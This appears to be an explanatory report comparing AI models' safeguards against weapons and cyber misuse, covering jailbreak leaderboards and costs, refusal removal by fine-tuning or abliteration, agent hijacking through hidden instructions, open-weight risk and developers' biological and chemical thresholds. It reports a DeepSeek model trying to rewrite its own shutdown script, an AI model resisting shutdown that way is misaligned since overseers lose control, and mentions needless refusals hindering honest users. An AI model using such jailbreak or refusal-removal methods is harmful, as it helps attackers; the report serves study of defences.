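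The missed jailbreaks are a bigger problem, especially in biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60. If the graders missed each answer with a probability of one third, a biology attack that worked on every request would score 67% on average and reach the 75% bar less than one time in ten. A strong jailbreak may produce clearer answers that the graders miss less often, and FAR.AI did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, missed jailbreaks could partly explain a count of zero in biology.

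The hand labels are more reassuring for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The team read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbreaks but reversed all five after rechecking them without seeing the earlier verdicts, which left no jailbreaks for either model. The graders therefore probably did not overlook widespread failures in those two models. The sample did not include Fable 5 or Sol.

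Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Nikolić, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that a jailbreak can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer frontier models, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Timm and colleagues doubt that any such loss would be large enough to change their ranking. But their study measures how often a model tries to help an attacker, not how much that help increases the attacker's ability to cause harm (uplift).

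### Where the safeguards failed

In the random search, 63 of 1,000 attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, so Grok's worse result is unlikely to be due to chance. Expert guidance greatly raised the success rate, to 77% on Grok (385 of 500 attacks) and 46% on Gemini (231 of 500). None of the 1,500 random and expert-guided attacks worked on Fable 5 or Sol.

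The expert-guided attacks succeeded more often than the random ones, but mostly by exploiting the same weak points. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and field for Grok and Gemini by how often attacks succeeded, and the order was almost the same for both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Biology was the exception. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and the expert-guided attacks found none on Grok 4.5 either. The companies' filters help explain this. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, but almost none in the other fields. Grok's filter blocked over 80% of the biology requests and 39% of the chemical ones, but few of the others.

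Anthropic's filter blocked every request in every field. OpenAI's filter blocked most biology and cyber requests but few in the other three fields, yet Sol had no universal jailbreaks in those three either. So filters that act before the model answers can't fully explain Sol's result.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, gives two reasons why biology is better defended. Companies started with biology, partly because of their voluntary commitments, and safeguards take about a year to prepare. It is also easier to separate harmful from legitimate requests in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns ordinary manufacturing. Broad filters inconvenience honest users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

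A newer version of a model isn't always better protected. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI also calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by dividing the amount spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The headline figures were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

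A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on an imaginary attacker who tests attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests to be confident that they work at least 75% of the time. The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is

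cost = c × n × (V / W) × D,

where *c* is the average price of a request, *n* the average number of requests spent on each attack, *V* the number of attacks in the pool and *W* the number expected to pass both tests. *D* is a correction that raises the cost when the working attacks are near-copies of each other.

| Estimated cost of one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
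|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Cyberattack | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

When the search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, for a statistical reason explained below, and report the result as a lower bound. This bound depends heavily on how many random attacks FAR.AI tried. If 10,000 had failed instead of 1,000, the same method would have given about $142,000.

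FAR.AI claims in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that the gap between the least and most robust models is more than a hundredfold. That holds for Grok, where the gap is about 245-fold ($58 versus $14,200). For Gemini, at $278, it is about fiftyfold.

Both ratios compare a simple average with a bound from the more elaborate estimate. With the elaborate estimate for every model, the gap outside biology is 69 to 139 times for Grok and 24 to 46 times for Gemini, depending on the field. These are minimum gaps, because the true cost for Fable 5 and Sol could be far higher. The gaps also depend on how clever the hypothetical attacker is. An attacker who skips the cheap first test would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini, almost half of $14,200. The order of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions FAR.AI tried.

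FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one of these results by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that works in every field. An attack counts even if it works in only one field, and no attack reached the bar on Grok 4.5 in biology.

The estimates cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time, the work of building tools like FAR.AI's, or accounts lost to bans. Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present, because resellers make it cheap to get a new account. Including these costs would raise all the figures, and could change the ranking if one company catches attackers much faster than another. A cost of $14,200 might put off a lone amateur, but an organised criminal group could easily pay it.

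### What zero successes can show

A thousand failures in a row don't prove that no attack works. If a share *p* of all possible combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random without a single success would be

(1 − p)^1000.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so if more than 0.3% of the combinations worked, a result of zero would be quite surprising. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tries. The rule is also why Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3. Their chart uses the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious method that puts the upper limit at 0.38%.

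Because 0.38% of 100 million combinations is 380,000, FAR.AI's random search can't rule out that hundreds of thousands of combinations of its building blocks work on Fable 5 or Sol, though the true number could also be zero.

Some attackers could also succeed for much less than $14,200. That figure is the average cost if 0.3% of attacks work, although Timm and colleagues present it as the least an attacker would have to spend. At that success rate, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak for $1,420 or less.

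The 500 expert-guided attacks add useful evidence because they worked so often on Grok and Gemini. But one person chose them, and not at random, so they don't support a similar upper limit. The study also doesn't show whether Fable 5 or Sol has stronger safeguards, since it found no universal jailbreaks for either.

Many successful jailbreaks are much easier to interpret than none, and FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this difference. A model meets the standard if none of a defined set of common jailbreaks can reliably get harmful help from it in the five fields. Meeting it requires only defences that are publicly documented and that several developers already use. A model that fails could therefore have been better protected with known methods, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the set. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Timm and colleagues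 attribute the other two models' stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

### Whether the models were equally capable

FAR.AI compared the models' safeguards, not their overall risk. It chose each company's latest flagship without matching the models on capability, and Timm and colleagues report no capability scores for them. Choosing flagships matches capability only loosely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already Google's entry in a first round of tests at the end of June, while the other three companies had all released newer models by the final round in mid-July.

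If Gemini was less capable than Sol, the difference in risk is smaller than the difference in jailbreak costs suggests. If, hypothetically, half of all attackers got past Gemini's safeguards and 5% got past Sol's, Gemini would still be riskier unless Sol gave successful attackers more than ten times as much uplift. Uplift could differ that much if only one of the models can do a task at all.

A capability score also can't replace a test of safeguards. In December 2025, Xander Davies of AISI presented data from a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in many different situations. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared the models' resistance to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better on average, but GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the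 variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

That figure is less precise than it looks. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability and didn't say in his talk how many models the comparison included. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but with 20 models, for example, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.66.

Tests on a single model make a better argument because its capability stays the same across them. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Gemini's filters show a similar split between biology and everything else. Davies also described two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer one. He credits the gain to companies' targeted investment in safeguards. AISI had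 still broken every model it had tried.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because each needs its own long, expensive search. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where FAR.AI found no jailbreaks.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had developed one before the model's release. FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards than AISI did, but a model could pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to a few skilled attackers. Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break a current OpenAI or Anthropic model.

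Tests by Cisco suggest that adaptive attacks narrow the gaps between developers without removing them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 hosted models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Against Claude models, a few percent of the single prompts succeeded, compared with between 11% and 16% of the multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, at 88%.

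This gives the same broad order for the four companies that FAR.AI tested. But Cisco found the lowest rate of all, about 8%, in Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which did relatively badly on single prompts. The order also depends on settings. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its failure rate, which would put it ahead of Gemini. FAR.AI ran both models at their highest reasoning level, so the ranking may differ at other settings.

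### Other benchmarks, other rankings

An older benchmark had already shown a similar divide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (November 2025) listed results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where 1 is the best score. The scores were 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok 4.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ran 46 tests on 121 models. On jailbreak resistance, scored out of 100, Claude-4.5 got 98.5, GPT-5 90.2, Grok 4.1 78.1, Grok 4 73.2 and Gemini 3 70.3. OpenAI and Anthropic are still ahead of Google and xAI, but here Gemini is behind Grok. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than all of them, at 99.5. Size made little difference within the Qwen3.5 family, where a model with 9 billion parameters scored 98.8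 and one with 122 billion scored 99.2.

aiXamine tested older models than FAR.AI did, which could explain part of the disagreement, and it used different tests. Its jailbreak score combines three published tests that any developer can prepare for, and it doesn't focus on weapons. Performance on one kind of jailbreak is also a poor guide to performance on another. In aiXamine's tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories was 47 points. Qwen's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

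The overall aiXamine ranking is different again, because it also covers privacy, fairness, factual accuracy and needless refusals. GPT-5 comes first, Gemini 3 second and Claude-4.5 joint third. Across all the models, those with better jailbreak resistance tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation between resistance and the score for answering such requests was −0.39). Needless refusals may matter a great deal to a hospital choosing an assistant, but they have little bearing on catastrophic misuse.

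Results for OpenAI differ more sharply. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, but the model entered the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (F5 Labs, 2026) with a security score of 65, well below Qwen3.5-27B at 77. A later version of the leaderboard ranked the newer Grok 4.7 third, with 93.

These disagreements make any single ranking a poor basis for choosing the safest model, but they weaken FAR.AI's narrower finding less. A good score on general harmful requests doesn't offset hundreds of working jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks, and an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to a model with weaker ones.

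### The companies' replies and newer models

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. SpaceXAI and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards for its model's results.

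Shah has a point, because FAR.AI gives every request in a field the same weight, and Gemini held up under random search in biology, where a successful attack could kill far more people than a bomb. But he doesn't dispute the failures in the other four fields in his reply, and FAR.AI's experts had reviewed the technical requests for potential harm. Developers may disagree about what is urgent. Gleave says, without naming the companies, that one will treat a serious universal jailbreak as a top priority while another replies that fixing it is not on its roadmap.

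FAR.AI planned to add new flagship models as companies released them, along with a section for open-weight models. The July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, and a company's position in July may not hold for those models. A tracker that Gray Swan launched in December found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

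## Downloadable models compared with hosted models

FAR.AI attacked four hosted models, whose developers could add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and fix reported weaknesses. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI release leading models this way, and OpenAI and Google have released smaller ones. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted models available at the same time, but they can still be riskier because an attacker who downloads one faces few obstacles.

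### What changes when the weights are public

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, the developer's servers check the account, a filter may block the request, the model may refuse it, and another filter may block the answer. The developer may later notice a pattern of misuse and ban the user. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. They can run it on their own machines without an account, filters or a log that the developer could read.

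A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights, but the new owner can remove them. One way is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Another is abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits it out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Only one person has to do this, since they can share the altered copy.

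Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies from other people's computers. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the filters or withdraw it. A licence doesn't help much with open-weight models either. Moonshot attached commercial conditions to the weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A ransomware gang has no reason to obey those conditions, although a cloud company does.

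An attacker who downloads a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. An attacker would need expensive servers or a hosting company that does little to vet its customers. The cost of use is less of a barrier. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

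An open-weight model can be riskier than a more capable model if it helps more attackers. In the earlier invented example, Model A let through 20% of 1,000 attackers and gave each an uplift of 2 percentage points, which led to 4 extra successes. If an open-weight Model C gave all 1,000 attackers an uplift of 1 point, it would lead to 10 extra successes. Model C would be as risky as Model A even if its uplift were only 0.4 points, a fifth of Model A's. These figures assume that every attacker can run Model C and find a copy that doesn't refuse requests. If only 40% could, an uplift of 1 point would lead to 4 extra successes, the same as Model A.

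### What openness offers in return

Open weights have advantages for honest users. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. The developer can't change or discontinue that copy, so the organisation isn't tied to one supplier. Outsiders can also study the model's internals, and AISI relies on this for some of its safety research.

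Cybersecurity defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse their requests. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a breach in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on US frontier models blocked its requests. A vetted-access programme, such as OpenAI's, could in principle have met this need, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

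Other defensive benefits don't depend on publishing the weights, because a developer can provide them with a hosted model. For example, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, his reason is that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right that defences can spread widely, but that takes time, and an attacker can use a newly downloaded model the same day.

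Criminals use open models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This doesn't show that the model let the hackers do more than they otherwise could have, because some of the attacks might have succeeded with another tool or with none.

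### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

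CAISI (2026) estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, finding it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included private ones that developers can't prepare for, so its estimate is probably fairer.

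CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

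The lag varies by field. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5, scoring 96% or 97% compared with 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

AISI tested the cyberattack skills of open models with the same two kinds of test it gave GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, separate tasks (70 this time) and simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the networks it matched only the older Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's cyber skills equal to those of Opus 4.6.

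| Tester and field | Open-weight model | Hosted model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

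AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, which would make them look slightly further behind than they are. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.5, rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills about level with those of the hosted models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but found it less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

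### Why the date of the comparison matters

A claim that an open model is "as capable as a US frontier model" should include the date of the US model it refers to. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched the cyber skills of February's hosted models. By then GPT-5.5 was generally available, and it scored 41% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

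Comparing models available on the same day shows which one an attacker would choose now, while comparing equally capable models, such as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much difference the release method makes. A report that mixes the two comparisons can make downloadable models look harmless because they are less capable than the newest hosted model, or as dangerous as that model when they aren't.

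Defenders can use the lag between hosted and open models to prepare, as they could while Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but past lags may not predict the next one. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't show whether open models will quickly repeat the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, give mixed evidence on how far downloadable models lag hosted ones. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before April. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average. Opus 4.6, released a little over five months earlier, had averaged 16, so on that measure the lag was about what AISI had found for other open models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability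 to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest hosted models did so in 20 on average.

A month later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it trailed both on ExploitBench. These are the company's own results, and CyberGym scores vary widely with the version of the test. If the results are accurate, open models may have caught up at finding flaws sooner than at exploiting them, a difference that a single figure for the cyber lag would not show.

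### What CAISI's safeguard tests measured

In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in security, performance and cost. The results in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 are more mixed and depend heavily on the kind of misuse.

One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for stronger attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the hosted US models.

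The unaltered model is the right one to test for hijacking, because the victim is an honest user who has no reason to remove its safeguards. The good result is therefore meaningful, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim, made in a Just Security opinion article, that no Chinese model would come close to passing the security standards the article proposes.

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill without stating any malicious intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US models.

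GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The difference between SaferAI's result and CAISI's result on 30 requests may come from the wording, since GLM-5.2 seems to react more to stated intent, which an attacker can leave out, than to the danger of the task.

Safeguards on other open models were also weak. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

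CAISI's design has several limits:

- The US models ran with their developers' filters on, while the open models ran without any. That matches what someone who downloads the weights would get, but it doesn't show how safe Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own hosted services are.
- All the US models in the safeguard tests were hosted and all the Chinese ones were open-weight. The tests therefore can't separate the effect of publishing the weights from differences between the developers. Adding a US open-weight model and a hosted Chinese one would help.
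- The biology test scored how often and how fully a model answered, not whether the answers were correct.
- CAISI didn't test any model with its refusals removed, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound for that reason.

The last limit matters most for catastrophic misuse. An attacker prepared to spend months on a weapon will also spend a day finding or making a version of GLM-5.2 that doesn't refuse. For that attacker, differences in refusal rates between open models hardly matter, so the relevant comparison is between the models' full capabilities.

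### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can measure those full capabilities before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It trained them further to make them as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and tested them before and after. It compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of its own hosted model o3 adjusted to refuse less.

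The gpt-oss models were good at answering long written questions and at practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks often leave out. They were much worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On one set of written questions, the version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero only because it refused to answer.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was already available, since another open-weight model scored at or near its level. This argument about marginal risk, with existing open models as the baseline, is reasonable for one release, but the baseline rises each time. If ten developers each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, each can call its own step small, but the tenth model will be 63% more capable than the one before the series began. A developer that relies on this argument should also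 say how much absolute risk it would accept.

Even thorough testing before release doesn't establish the most that a downloadable model could be made to do. The developer has only a few weeks or months to test it, and people will keep improving it for years afterward with new tools and training data.

Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will now approve hosted use and the release of weights separately, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Whenever it plans to release a model's weights, it will test the model without the guardrails of its hosted service in four fields: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An internal committee must approve the release if the model equals or beats the strongest open model in any of these fields.

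Removing the guardrails brings the test closer to a worst case, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unless DeepSeek also removes those through further training, its procedure will be weaker than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Some developers try to make the published model less dangerous. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. If a model really lacks a skill, an attacker gains nothing by removing its refusals. This protection lasts only as long as it is expensive to train the skill back in, so a worst-case test should include an attempt to retrain it. Alibaba went further and kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model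 private.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights under the permissive MIT licence. That is enough time to fix some flaws the model has found, but not to get the fixes onto most people's machines. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people altered or used the model once the weights were public.

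Outsiders can rarely check any of this work. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. The public therefore can't assess most of these models from their developers' own reports. The count doesn't show that Chinese companies test less than US developers, because the companies may have run private tests and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable US figure.

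### Why a safety score understates an open model's risk

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that evaluates Chinese and foreign models, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring project, which gives each model a capability score and a safety score and combines them into a single risk index. Open-weight and proprietary models score about the same overall on that index.

That doesn't mean they are equally risky. Take a simplified index, with invented numbers, in which

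risk = capability × (1 − safety).

A hosted model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 0.9 has a risk of 8. An open model with a capability of 70 and the same safety score has a risk of 7, so it looks slightly safer. If someone removes the open model's refusals and its safety score falls to 0.1, its risk rises to 63. The hosted model's users can't remove its refusals, although a jailbreak can have a similar effect until the developer fixes it.

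The unaltered model's score is still useful for assessing the risks from accidents and from honest users, who mostly run the model without altering it. For deliberate misuse, a fair index would use the altered model's score, or at least report both.

Concordia AI's work on DeepSeek shows how much a provider's guardrails can matter. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails on and 40% with them off. A customer of the hosted service would face roughly the lower rate, while anyone running the downloaded weights would face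 the higher one unless they added their own guardrails.

### When hosted weights are stolen

A hosted model keeps its advantage only while its weights are secure. Model B in the invented example, which only 1% of attackers could use, led to 0.16 extra successes, but to 20 if a thief passed its weights to every attacker. If *q* is the chance of such a theft, the expected number is

0.16 × (1 − q) + 20 × q.

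This reaches 4, the figure for Model A, when *q* is about 19%. Restricting access therefore makes Model B the safer choice if the chance of its theft is below about 19% and Model A's weights are secure. The calculation assumes the worst kind of theft, in which the weights are posted online. A government that steals a model may instead keep it for one team, which adds far fewer attackers, though the team may be very skilled.

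Theft of the weights is also different from unauthorised use. The Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly used the model where it was already running. A developer can cut off such access once it finds out, but it can't cut off access to a stolen copy on somebody else's servers.

Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, since the description would help intruders. Outsiders therefore have very little information for estimating *q* for any developer. Nearly all the companies promise in their safety policies to take measures to protect the weights, but outsiders can't tell from these promises how well the measures work.

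OpenAI has published more about the related problem of containing its own models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet probably also makes it harder to copy weights out. But the company has to run the finished model on servers that customers can reach. Tests of whether a model can escape also provide little evidence about whether a spy with an employee's password could get in.

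## How four developers classify biological and chemical weapons risk

OpenAI tested how much gpt-oss could help with biology before it published the weights. Developers of hosted models face a similar question about biological and chemical weapons before each release, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each answer it with their own rule. Anthropic uses the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. xAI used to limit the share of dangerous questions a model could answer, but its June 2026 framework no longer contains that limit.

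These labels are a poor way to rank models by danger. The companies measure danger against different baselines, and they sometimes apply a label before they know whether a model has the corresponding capability.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. This threshold, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, concerns known weapons.

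The CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits who can develop them. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, but that would need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it didn't have the model. The weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

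For a CB-1 model, Anthropic promises what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, with exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also commits to testing its own safeguards by attacking them, paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and protecting the model's weights from theft. For a CB-2 model, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most likely routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

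OpenAI draws a similar line between known and new weapons. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, classifies a model as High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

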